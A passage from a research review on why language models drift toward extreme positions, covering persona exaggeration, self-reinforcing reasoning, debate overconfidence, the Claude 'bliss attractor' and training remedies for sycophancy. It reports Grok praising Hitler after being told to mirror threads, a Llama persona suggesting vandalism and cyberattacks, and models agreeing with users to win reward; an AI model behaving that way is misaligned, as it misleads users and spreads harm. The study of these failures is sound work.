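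Common remedies include adding more randomness, telling the model that people often hold mixed views, and giving each persona a life story. In tests, these weakened the connections between unrelated opinions, but mainly by making the personas answer inconsistently. Real people mostly give the same answer when asked again ten days later. It worked better to give each persona stable departures from the party line, such as being somewhat more conservative than its party on one issue.

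In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) looked for the words that cause the exaggeration. They turned real people's survey answers into instructions such as "You are a strong Democrat", then asked each persona to rate how warmly it felt toward both parties from 0 to 100. The gap between the ratings of a persona's own party and the other party was 15 points wider than in the survey. Removing statements about whom the persona loved or hated brought the gap back to the survey's value. Some of the exaggeration probably came from turning ratings into words, since the instructions expressed a rating of 90 or more as "You love" and a rating of 10 or less as "You hate".

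Other answers depended on the party label. With the full description, every Democratic persona called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican persona said the same of Democrats. Removing the love and hate statements made almost no difference to these answers, but removing the party label as well softened them. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a model treats each statement in a description as an instruction to act on, even if the real person hardly cared about the issue. Adding an unrelated detail, "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer", didn't reduce the political polarization.

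The researchers then let the personas follow one another on a simulated social network, which split almost completely along party lines. When they removed the partisan statements from the private descriptions, cross-party ties became much more common. Removing the statements only from the public profiles changed little. The split therefore depended more on the role each persona was playing than on the partisan statements in other personas' profiles.

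A chatbot that exaggerates a group's views can still be more accurate than a person's own guess about that group. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that chatbots playing a Democrat and a Republican both expressed more extreme views than the partisans they represented. But Democrats underestimated Republicans' support for environmentally friendly consumption so badly that the Republican chatbot was much more accurate than they were.

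In all these studies, researchers told the model whom to play. That includes Seckin and colleagues' target, which became more committed to its beliefs in conversation. The studies are good evidence that a model exaggerates a role once it has one, but they don't show that ten arguments for a plastics ban are enough to give it the role of a campaigner.

### The most typical member of a group

Self-categorization theory explains group polarization in a way that resembles role completion more closely than explanations based on persuasion or social comparison do. John Turner (not the critic of rating scales mentioned earlier), Margaret Wetherell and Michael Hogg set out this explanation in a 1989 paper, *Referent informational influence and group polarization*. The theory holds that people who think of themselves as members of a group move toward the position they see as most typical of it. This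 position, the group's prototype, can be more extreme than the group's average because it also has to set the group apart from outsiders.

The theory measures how typical a position is with the meta-contrast ratio. For a member $i$ with position $x_i$, it is

$$MCR_i = \frac{\text{average distance from } x_i \text{ to the outsiders' positions}}{\text{average distance from } x_i \text{ to the other members' positions}}$$

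The member with the highest ratio is the most typical. Suppose a group has members at 0, +1, +2 and +3, and two outsiders who oppose the ban are at −3 and −2.

| Member | Distance to outsiders | Distance to other members | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| +1 | 3.5 | 1.33 | 2.63 |
| +2 | 4.5 | 1.33 | 3.38 |
| +3 | 5.5 | 2.00 | 2.75 |

The prototype is at +2, while the group's initial average is 1.5. If all four members conform to the prototype, the average rises by half a point, and the most extreme member moves back from +3 to +2. So this process can produce group polarization and take individual members past the group's initial average, but it doesn't take anyone past the group's most extreme initial position.

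The prototype also depends on who the outsiders are. If the group compared itself with radicals at +3, the members at 0 and +1 would tie for the highest ratio, and the prototype would move down. An experimenter could test this in a language model by keeping the same ten arguments for the ban and adding a sentence about who disagrees with the author. The model's answer should move up if the sentence describes industry lobbyists who reject any restriction, and down if it describes activists who want to ban all packaging. Both shifts could come from a representation of what a typical supporter thinks, without any desire to look good to peers.

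Models do seem to form such ideas partly by contrast. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked several models, including GPT-4, to place the Democratic and Republican parties on survey questions about issues such as health insurance. They compared the answers with how party supporters placed themselves, and with how people placed the parties. They describe exaggeration with a formula that pushes the estimate for one group away from the other:

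$$\text{estimate for a group} = (1 + \gamma) \times \text{its real average} - \gamma \times \text{the other group's real average}$$

Suppose Republicans really average 5 and Democrats 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the estimates become 6 and 2. On average, the models exaggerated the parties' positions more than people did. Warning the models about this kind of stereotyping, or asking them to give reasons, reduced the exaggeration but didn't remove it.

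The models' answers and the supporters' answers aren't entirely comparable, because the models placed the parties while the supporters placed themselves, and a party's leaders and programme may really be more extreme than its voters. This objection is weaker for the comparison with people who were asked to place the parties, since they answered the same question as the models.

### Changes inside the model

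Researchers can also look for a change of role in a model's internal activity. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave it yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones by the model's internal activity. They also included prompts that told the model it was "opposite day", so that the classifier couldn't succeed just by tracking which answer the model was expected to give. For a question $q$ with true answer $a^+$ and false answer $a^-$, the classifier gives each answer a score $\phi$. The measure of interest is

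$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \left[ \phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-) \right]$$

A positive margin means that the true answers look truer to the classifier, and a negative one means that the false answers do.

The researchers then placed prewritten conversations in the context, as if the model had taken part in them. In one, the model's character claimed to be conscious. In another, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. In both, the margin for questions on the topic turned negative, while the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same. Accuracy followed a similar pattern, dropping from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

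Either a change of belief or a change of role could explain those results, but a further test favours a change of role. Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. If the arguments had persuaded the model, we would expect their effect to build up or cancel out over the debate, not reverse each time the other side spoke.

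Stories had much less effect than conversations. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the margin, and a story about a language model that becomes conscious shifted it only somewhat more. The model therefore seems to be influenced less by what it reads than by what its own character has apparently said. That makes the plastics example less worrying, because ten arguments pasted in by a user don't appear as the assistant's words.

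The study covers only a few conversations and did not verify that the internal changes cause the answers. Its yes-or-no questions also can't show a move from mild to strong support. The results make it plausible that a model's answers depend on the role it is playing at that moment, but they don't show whether that role is more extreme than the text it came from.

### Grok in July 2025

One public case looks much like role completion. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in replies on X. xAI apologized a few days later and blamed an update to the software around the model. The company said the update, which was active for 16 hours, had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including posts with extremist views.

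xAI also named the instructions it considered responsible. One told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in its reply. Others told it to reply like a human and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. According to xAI, these led Grok to stick to what earlier posts in a thread had said, hate speech included, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

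If xAI is right, the thread implied a kind of speaker and Grok continued as one. But Grok had also been explicitly instructed to match the tone of the thread, so the case can't show that a model would do so on its own. The instruction about political correctness also pushed Grok in a particular direction, whatever the thread contained. Musk's explanation at the time, that Grok had been "too eager to please", was closer to sycophancy. xAI said it had found the faulty lines through experiments, but its statement gave no figures and didn't compare Grok's replies with the posts they answered. Readers therefore can't tell from the statement whether Grok went further than the users or only matched the worst of them.

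### How stable is the assistant's character?

Developers train an assistant on a very large number of examples of one calm, helpful character. This gives the model a strong starting assumption about who is speaking, which delays the shift toward an extreme position but can't prevent it as long as every argument counts as evidence about the speaker. In the invented example, suppose the starting probabilities are 0.98 for balanced, 0.015 for moderate and 0.005 for zealous. The expected position is then 0.03 before any arguments and only 0.7 after six, but 2.2 after ten. If the markers between speakers make clear that the arguments are someone else's, they need not count as evidence about the assistant at all. It is then much more plausible that a few arguments from a stranger would hardly affect who is speaking.

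In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far models drift from this character. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer questions as themselves and as 275 characters, ranging from consultants to ghosts. They then took the difference between a model's average internal activity when answering as itself and when playing the characters, and called this direction the Assistant axis. A reply's position along the axis shows how much the model is acting as its usual self. "Zealot" was among the five roles least like the Assistant in Gemma and Llama, and "moderate" was among the five traits most like it in Gemma.

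Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three tested models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. They drifted even though nobody was trying to make them misbehave, which counts against the idea that training leaves one fixed character. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only loosely ties a model to the Assistant.

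However, the drift didn't accumulate as the invented example would suggest. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen took on the role of a broker who helps with insider trading. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful request about half the time. The default character can therefore return when the conversation prompts it. A user who pastes in ten arguments might get a more typical Assistant answer by asking for a rating in a separate message than by asking in the same one.

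The four kinds of conversation did not include political arguments, and the models were not frontier systems or trained for long reasoning. The axis also doesn't measure extremity. Ghosts and zealots are both far from the Assistant on it, and a model could stay calm, helpful and in character while its support for a plastics ban rises from 65 to 85.

One of the examples connects the axis with extreme advice. The researchers prompted Llama to act as an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. Llama suggested vandalism and cyberattacks. When the researchers pushed its internal activity toward the Assistant end of the axis, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. This is only one example that the researchers selected, and the prompt assigned the role openly.

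Lu and colleagues also developed a milder version of this method, which could test role completion on the plastics question. It changes the model's activity only when that activity drifts too far from the Assistant, and then holds it at a normal level. This cut harmful replies to prompts with assigned personas by nearly 60% without reducing the models' scores on ability tests. An experimenter could apply the intervention while a model reads ten arguments for the ban, then ask for a rating. If the rating stayed near 65 with the intervention and rose to 85 without it, a change of character would be a likely cause. If it rose to 85 either way, the cause would have to be something that can happen while the model remains the Assistant, such as persuasion or agreement with the user.

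## The model's own words as one-sided input

A model asked why it rates the plastics ban at 65 will probably list reasons to support the ban. The doubts that kept the rating below 100 may get one sentence at the end, or none. The list stays in the context and can affect everything the model writes afterwards, just like a list pasted in by a user. If the next answer is 70, the next explanation may be even more one-sided. This loop can occur without anyone else arguing for the ban, though a small push can start it. A user's remark about dirty beaches might move the first answer from 65 to 68, and the model's own explanations could then push later answers higher.

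The loop can also run within a single reply. A rating can depend on the model's reasons only if they come before it.

A model that leans toward the plastics ban would list much the same reasons whether or not the ban is a good idea, so its list, like a campaigner's, carries little new information about plastics. Writing out its reasoning can still improve a model's answer, for example when it works through a calculation or brings up an objection it had missed. But if the lean determines which reasons the model writes, those reasons don't justify a stronger lean.

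Lampinen and colleagues' experiments suggest that statements apparently made by a model's own character affect the model more than a story does. Some of Cisneros-Velarde's prompts made it look as if the model had already agreed with each argument. In both cases, though, the researchers supplied the words, whereas the loop described here requires a model's position to shift in response to words it generated itself.

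### Thinking alone and repeating oneself

People's opinions can become more extreme just from thinking. In a 1973 experiment by Sadler and Tesser, participants had either a likeable or a dislikeable partner. Some then thought about the partner, while others did something distracting. Those who thought about a likeable partner ended up liking the partner more than the distracted group did, and those who thought about a dislikeable partner ended up liking the partner less. They also had more thoughts that fitted their opinion than the distracted group, but no fewer that went against it.

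Abraham Tesser's 1978 explanation, as Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) summarize it, is that thinking about something makes a person's beliefs about it more consistent with their overall opinion of it. Downing and colleagues found a similar effect of speaking. They asked people to state their attitudes on some political issues more often than on others, and attitudes became more extreme on the issues that came up more often.

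An ordinary discussion mixes this effect with the effect of listening. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) separated the two in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*. They formed 35 groups of four students who were on the same side of five political issues. The students met in pairs for fifteen one-minute exchanges, in which each spoke for half a minute on an assigned issue. The researchers varied, almost independently, how often each student spoke about an issue (up to six times) and how often they heard about it (up to five times).

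At the end, the students rated the issues on a 29-point scale, so the most extreme rating was 14 points from the middle. Each time a student had stated an opinion, their final rating was 0.09 points further from the middle on average, or about half a point after six times. Hearing an opinion once more added 0.05 points, which could easily be chance. Hearing from one more person added 0.21 points, a borderline result. The experiment shows a small effect of speaking, but not that speaking matters more than listening.

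The effect of speaking was larger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. The correlation was 0.62 among 16 groups that Brauer and colleagues examined in detail. They had chosen groups with especially large or small effects, which tends to inflate a correlation, but in a second experiment the effect was also stronger when the researchers told students to use one another's arguments than when they told students not to. A chatbot may be in a similar situation when a user repeats its points with approval.

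Repetition may not change the opinion itself. *Real or Artifact?* (Norris, 2011) considers whether people misread ambiguous rating scales and answer according to how confident they feel. A language model's ratings could have the same problem.

### The Martingale Score

Bayes' rule offers a way to look for the loop without knowing the right answer. A rational reader may expect to change their mind, but can't expect to change it in a particular direction. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and expects to be at 0.9 after more thought should already be at 0.9. Formally, for every prior belief $p$,

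$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta b \mid b_{\text{prior}} = p] = 0$$

where $\Delta b$ is the later belief minus the earlier one. This is the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test it by fitting a straight line to many changes of belief:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \epsilon$$

The score is the slope, $\beta_1$, which equals the covariance of $\Delta b$ and $b_{\text{prior}}$ divided by the variance of $b_{\text{prior}}$. If the average change is zero at every prior belief, the covariance and the slope are both zero. A positive slope means higher prior beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones.

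Suppose the slope is 0.10 and a model starts at 0.4 on one question and 0.8 on another. The second belief then changes by 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04 more than the first at each step. Whether either belief becomes more extreme also depends on the intercept, $\beta_0$:

| Intercept | Change from 0.4 | Change from 0.8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.04 | +0.08 | Only the second moves away from 0.5 |
| −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.03 | Both move away from 0.5 |
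| −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.02 | Only the first moves away from 0.5 |

All three rows have the same score. In the middle row, each step increases a belief's distance from 0.5 by 10%, so a model that starts at 0.8 reaches about 0.98 after five steps. He and colleagues tabulate only the slopes, so their scores show that updating is predictable, but not which stances became more extreme.

The researchers tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts from prediction sites, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a research paper. The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. The researchers ran each model with no special instructions, with instructions to question its own opinion, and with instructions to argue only for that opinion.

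With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions had a positive score. Scores averaged 0.103 on the value questions from Reddit and 0.037 on forecasting. For paper reviews, He and colleagues report an average of 0.086, but this matches their table only if the minus signs on the three negative scores are ignored. With the signs included, the average is 0.057. Oddly, all three negative scores came from models instructed to argue only for their existing opinion.

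Telling models to think critically barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without any. It helped somewhat with forecasting, where the chain-of-thought average fell from 0.031 to 0.018, but on value questions the average only fell from 0.100 to 0.095. A general warning therefore seems to do little on value questions, which are the ones most like the plastics ban.

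The way the researchers measured belief makes the scores harder to interpret. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the tested models' reasoning and gave its own probability for each step; the tested models did not report their beliefs. The score therefore partly shows how one-sided reasoning persuades another reader. The judging model was also given all the steps together, so it might have filled in a smooth rise or fall toward where the reasoning ends. That alone would produce a positive slope, because high beliefs would mostly still be rising and low ones still falling.

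Two people who did the same rating task largely agreed with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but their ratings could have the same problem. Random rating errors would instead lower the score, because a belief rated too high by accident tends to fall at the next step. In addition, He and colleagues found that forecasts tended to be less accurate when scores were further from zero, which suggests that the score reflects more than the judge's habits. They did not establish the same link for paper reviews.

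A score of zero wouldn't rule out the loop either. If a model picked a side at random in proportion to its belief and then argued itself into near-certainty, the changes in its belief would cancel out on average, as in Batista and Griffiths' calculation, so the slope would be zero. The score detects this only if the first measurement comes after the model has picked a side.

### Debaters who both expect to win

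Debates give a simpler check, because only one side can win. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran three-round debates on six policy motions with ten models. After each speech, the model that gave it bet between 0 and 100 on itself to win. The bets were private in most versions. The table shows the average bets and how often both sides ended above 75.

| Opponent | Opening | Rebuttal | Final speech | Both above 75 |
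|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| A copy, with public bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |
| A copy, after being told its chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |

In a single debate, both models can have grounds for optimism, because neither has read the other's latest speech when it bets. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go a little too far in calling it logically impossible for both sides to be above 75. But well-calibrated debaters' bets would average 50 over many debates, and the models' averages were far higher and kept rising.

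The order of the speeches helps narrow down the cause. At each bet, a model has read one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's: one against none, then two against one, then three against two. If it added up the arguments and gave both sides equal weight, its advantage would stay about the same. If it went by its share of the speeches, its confidence should fall. The rise in confidence suggests that models give their own arguments more weight or overestimate how well they have answered the other side.

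Models that were told their chance of winning was 50% still bet an average of 50.0 after writing their opening speech. Their confidence rose only after they had read the opponent's opening and written a rebuttal. In the other versions of the experiment, models didn't bet before the opening speech, so it is unclear how much of their initial overconfidence came from writing it. People are somewhat overconfident too. In an earlier study, college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average.

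The most effective remedy was to ask models to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they might. Their average bet then rose by only about 3 points, from 67.0 to 70.1. Brenner and colleagues got a similar improvement by asking people about the arguments they had not read.

The bets, though, measure a model's confidence in winning, not its position on the motion. The researchers also assigned the sides, so the models defended positions they might not have chosen.

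### Two copies talking to each other

Conversations between copies of one model can drift far even without an assigned topic. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model in May 2025, describes open-ended conversations between two copies. In 90–100% of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then moved on to effusive thanks and spiritual themes, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached subjects such as cosmic unity. Some ended in emojis or near silence. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation across 200 conversations, one of which contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times.

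Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it emerged without intentional training. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of test conversations in which the model had a specific task or role, including harmful ones. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage. The escalation therefore took time and might not have been visible in short conversations.

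Jake Eaton, interviewing Anthropic's Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish in *Claude Finds God*, calls the pattern "some sort of feedback loop". Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares it to having an image generator repeatedly copy a picture, which tends to end in caricature. Similarly, a lean too slight to notice in one reply could become obvious after thirty. Each copy of the model also responds warmly to the other's words and builds on them, much as the students in Brauer and colleagues' groups repeated one another's arguments. These conversations cannot show whether a copy is responding more to its own words or to its partner's.

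Newer models behave differently. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reports on 200 30-turn conversations for each of several models. The bliss state appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of the conversations by models from the 4.5 generation onward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 often ended up exchanging single emojis instead (in 66% and 57% of conversations, respectively). Claude Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular talk about being unable to finish. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists no section on such conversations.

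The loop doesn't always increase intensity. Models of different generations repeated themselves in different ways, which suggests that training determines where a loop leads. Ko and Geiping's pairs of models didn't escalate steadily either.

Newer models can still escalate. When a user sent Claude Mythos Preview only "hi", over and over, the model responded with confusion for about seven turns and then began making its own entertainment, often a story. The stories grew more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, and eventually the replies shrank to an emoji or a "hi". Because the user added almost nothing, the model was building almost entirely on its own words. But a model can make its stories more dramatic each time without becoming more extreme in its opinions.

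### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. This adds more of the model's own text to the loop, but also more chances to correct mistakes. Developers often train such models on problems with checkable answers, where correcting a bad step can earn a reward. It is uncertain whether the habit of self-correction carries over to questions like the plastics ban.

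There is some evidence that better reasoning reduces the problem. DeepSeek R1, the only model in He and colleagues' main comparison trained specifically for chain-of-thought reasoning, was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the others. Its chain-of-thought scores on the value questions averaged 0.051, compared with 0.112 for the other five models, though a score above zero still indicates some entrenchment. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. GPT-5.4 exaggerated mild arguments much less often when it had more time to reason and instructions to check its work.

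The debate results are less encouraging. Three models trained for reasoning (a small version of DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and o3-mini) had the three highest average opening bets against other models, between 77.5 and 79.1. But Prasad and Nguyen found no correlation between model type and overconfidence, and ten models are too few to settle the question. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, so the results may not hold for current ones.

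The plastics question could provide a more direct test. A model would rate the ban, write out its reasoning and rate the ban again, with the reasoning either left in the context or deleted. If the rating rose only when the reasoning was left in, the text would be the likely cause. Giving the same reasoning to a fresh copy of the model as a stranger's work would show whether the text has more influence when the model takes it to be its own. Some chat systems delete a model's reasoning after each reply and keep only the answer, which removes some of the text that feeds the loop but may also remove doubts the model considered.

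## What each explanation implies for training

A developer who wants to stop a model from drifting from 65 to 85 on the plastics ban first has to know why it drifts. Teaching the model to discount an advocate's arguments won't help much if it is agreeing with the user, nor will removing the reward for agreement help if the model counts every argument at full weight. Researchers have tried remedies for most of the possible causes, but they have mainly measured whether a model moves less or makes fewer errors. None of the experiments below tested whether a remedy keeps a model from taking a more extreme position than its source.

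### Counting evidence correctly

If models overcount arguments, the simplest remedy is to instruct them to count each source once. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this on a task with an exact answer. Two sources each gave three reports about a hidden fact. Every report was right 65% of the time, but reports from the same source could share errors, and the prompt explained how often they did. The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide, and how sure a reader who starts at 50% should be after seeing them.

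| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth in independent reports | Warranted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Counting the source once is right only in the last row. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction to do so in all 744 cases. Their answers were almost exactly right without the instruction and typically off by about 21 percentage points with it. The instruction also hurt Claude Haiku 5.5 when the errors were independent, but helped it by about as much when the reports were copies. Training a model to count every source once would teach it the same mistake, so it has to learn how much the reports overlap.

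*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a similar overreaction. Models read fabricated news reports containing false claims about invented people, which the models could not check. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report and 76% after three identical ones. When a note explained that the three were reprints of a single wire story, it accepted none. Three reprints still provide as much evidence as one report, so the note should have brought the figure back to about 64%. The model accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the note must have led it to reject those as well. Two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, hardly reacted to the note.

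Training can produce a finer distinction. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on sets of reports that stated which ones relayed an earlier observation and which added a new one. With $z$ for the model's log-odds of a yes, $e$ for the original observation, $r$ for relays of it and $n$ for a new observation, the training pushed the models toward two rules:

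$$z(e, r) = z(e), \qquad z(e, r, n) - z(e, r) = z(e, n) - z(e)$$

The first says that relays should change nothing. The second says that a new observation should have the same effect whether or not relays came before it. (The researchers calculated the right size of that effect with Bayes' rule and trained toward it.)

Huang and colleagues compared these models with copies trained only to give correct probabilities for individual sets of reports. After eight relays, the comparison models had drifted by about 1.0 in log-odds, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. The specially trained models drifted by about 0.1, and their errors in responding to new evidence were 41–44% smaller. Because a model could reduce drift by ignoring every report, the researchers also tested the models on pairs of reports with the same author and stated result, where one was a copy and the other a new observation.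 Qwen's score rose from 0.03 to 0.78 and Phi's from 0.07 to 0.77, where 1 means separating the two reports by the right amount and 0 means not separating them at all.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn to resist repetition without becoming stubborn. However, the task was synthetic, and the prompts stated each report's source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used less explicit cues. The 13 open models tested generally favored claims from governments and newspapers over those from individuals, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference. Fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources.

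Ten arguments for a plastics ban can all be different and still come from a campaigner who left out the other side, so removing copies doesn't correct for the omission. Enke's number task suggests a way to build training data for this problem. A developer could generate many cases in which a known rule decides which numbers or reports the model sees, calculate the right answer for each, and train the model on those answers. Some cases should use a fair sample, so that the model also learns when no adjustment for missing evidence is needed. Similar exercises could cover social comparison, for example by showing the model five people's ratings and telling it whether four of them copied the fifth.

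### Teaching Bayes' rule by example

A broader approach is to train a model to imitate an ideal reasoner. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a simulated flight-booking service. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the customer preferred. It had to infer from those choices how much the customer cared about price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

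A program that used exact Bayesian inference recommended the right flight 81% of the time after five rounds. Three mid-sized open models did so only 37–38% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and had improved little since the first round. The researchers then fine-tuned one version of each model on the customers' true preferred flights and another on the program's recommendations, including its early mistakes.

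| Model | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The program's imperfect guesses made better training data than the correct answers, probably because they showed how to act on incomplete evidence. The skill also carried over to other tasks without further training. The Bayesian-taught Gemma chose the right hotel 66% of the time, compared with 37% for the original, and the right product in a simulated web shop 73% of the time, up from 54%.

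Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of the trained Gemma models. They could read an estimate of the customer's preferences from the middle layers of the Bayesian-taught model, and changing that estimate partly changed the model's recommendations. So the model had learned more than surface habits. But it still put more probability on its top option than the ideal program did.

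Bayesian teaching could even make models overshoot more on one-sided arguments. The original models had updated too little, so the training taught them to update more. The customers revealed every choice, and nobody picked the evidence to mislead the model. A model that learned to trust evidence in this setting might move further after reading ten arguments from a campaigner. Adding customers who hide some of their choices, or a salesperson who reports only some of them, would make the training more relevant to one-sided input.

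### Rewarding consistent probabilities

No program can calculate the right answer on the plastics ban, but a developer can check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. BASIL, by Atwell and colleagues, does this by comparing models' estimates with Bayes' rule. Its simplest remedy corrects the estimates after the model has made them. It uses known outcomes to fit a correction to the model's starting estimates, then multiplies the odds of the later estimates by the same factor. Correcting both sets of estimates made the models more consistent with Bayes' rule, but correcting only the starting estimates made them less consistent.

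This can't reduce the user's influence, however. If the correction multiplies the odds by $c$, then the shift from odds $o_1$ before the user's opinion to $o_2$ after it is

$$\log(c\,o_2) - \log(c\,o_1) = \log o_2 - \log o_1$$

which is the same as before. The results bear this out: GPT-4o mini gave the user the same extra weight after the correction as before it. The method also needs known outcomes, which a policy question doesn't have.

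Atwell and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B in two ways. BayesSFT trained it on 600 of its own estimates, chosen because they agreed best with Bayes' rule. BayesDPO trained it to prefer the more consistent of two candidate estimates. Both methods reduced its errors relative to Bayes' rule, but their effects on sycophancy were mixed. The table gives shifts in log-odds.

| Training | Adding a named person's opinion | Changing the named person to the user | Total | Total, from five sampled answers |
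|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | +1.16 | +1.16 | +0.51 |
| BayesSFT | +0.66 | +0.12 | +0.78 | +0.77 |
| BayesDPO | +0.29 | +0.41 | +0.70 | +0.34 |

BayesSFT almost stopped the model from following the user more than other people, but largely by making it follow other people too. With five answers per question instead of one, the total shift was larger after BayesSFT than before. BayesDPO lowered the total with either one answer or five, so it looks more promising, although results from one very small model are weak evidence.

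He et al. suggest a training objective based on their Martingale Score, which measures how well a model's starting belief predicts how that belief later changes, but they did not try it. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) also leaves a training objective for stabilizing a model's reasoning to future research.

Training on the score alone would be risky, because a model that never changes its beliefs gets a perfect zero. If training pushed the score as low as possible, a model that always ended at 0.5 would do even better, because its changes would be $0.5 - b_{\text{prior}}$, which has a slope of −1. He and colleagues propose checking whether the model's forecasts become more accurate as the score improves. This would expose both problems for forecasts, but the check doesn't work for the plastics ban.

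Measurement error is another problem. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects the original score for a bias caused by noisy belief measurements, and finds no entrenchment in its own task. If the true slope is $\beta$, the variance of the starting beliefs is $V$ and independent measurement errors add variance $E$, the measured slope is roughly

$$\frac{\beta V - E}{V + E}$$

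If errors account for 5% of the variance, a true slope of 0.05 would appear as zero. The average slope He and colleagues measured for forecasts was smaller than 0.05, so training on the uncorrected score could stop while the model's reasoning was still pushing it toward its initial opinion.

### Removing the reward for agreement

If models drift because raters reward agreement, developers can change the reward. In the earlier example, agreeing answers had a score advantage of 0.41. Subtracting 0.41 from the score of every agreeing answer would leave the model's rate of agreement at its original 30%, no matter how strongly the model was optimized for reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive a penalty of this kind. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) instead lowered the reward when a simple classifier detected sycophancy in the reward model's internal activity.

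A penalty on agreement applies whether the user is right or wrong. It also may not prevent overshoot, since answers at +1 and +3 both agree with a user at +1. To discourage overshoot, the preference data would need pairs of answers that differ only in how extreme they are, with raters who know the user's position and choose the better-supported answer.

Consistency training avoids the need for new ratings. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a Google DeepMind study, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired plain questions with versions in which the user says they like a wrong answer. They trained the model to give the second version the same answer it had given to the plain question. They also tried training the model's internal activity, instead of its words, to match across the two versions.

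They tested four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from a standard knowledge test. Both methods were about equally effective at making the models less likely to follow the user's wrong suggestion. Training on the answers did not lower scores on the ordinary questions, and slightly raised them for the two largest Gemma models. With the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, they also replaced the internal activity directly, without training, which raised the share of answers that avoided the user's suggestion from 49% to 86%. Training the model to produce matching activity on its own reached only 64%.

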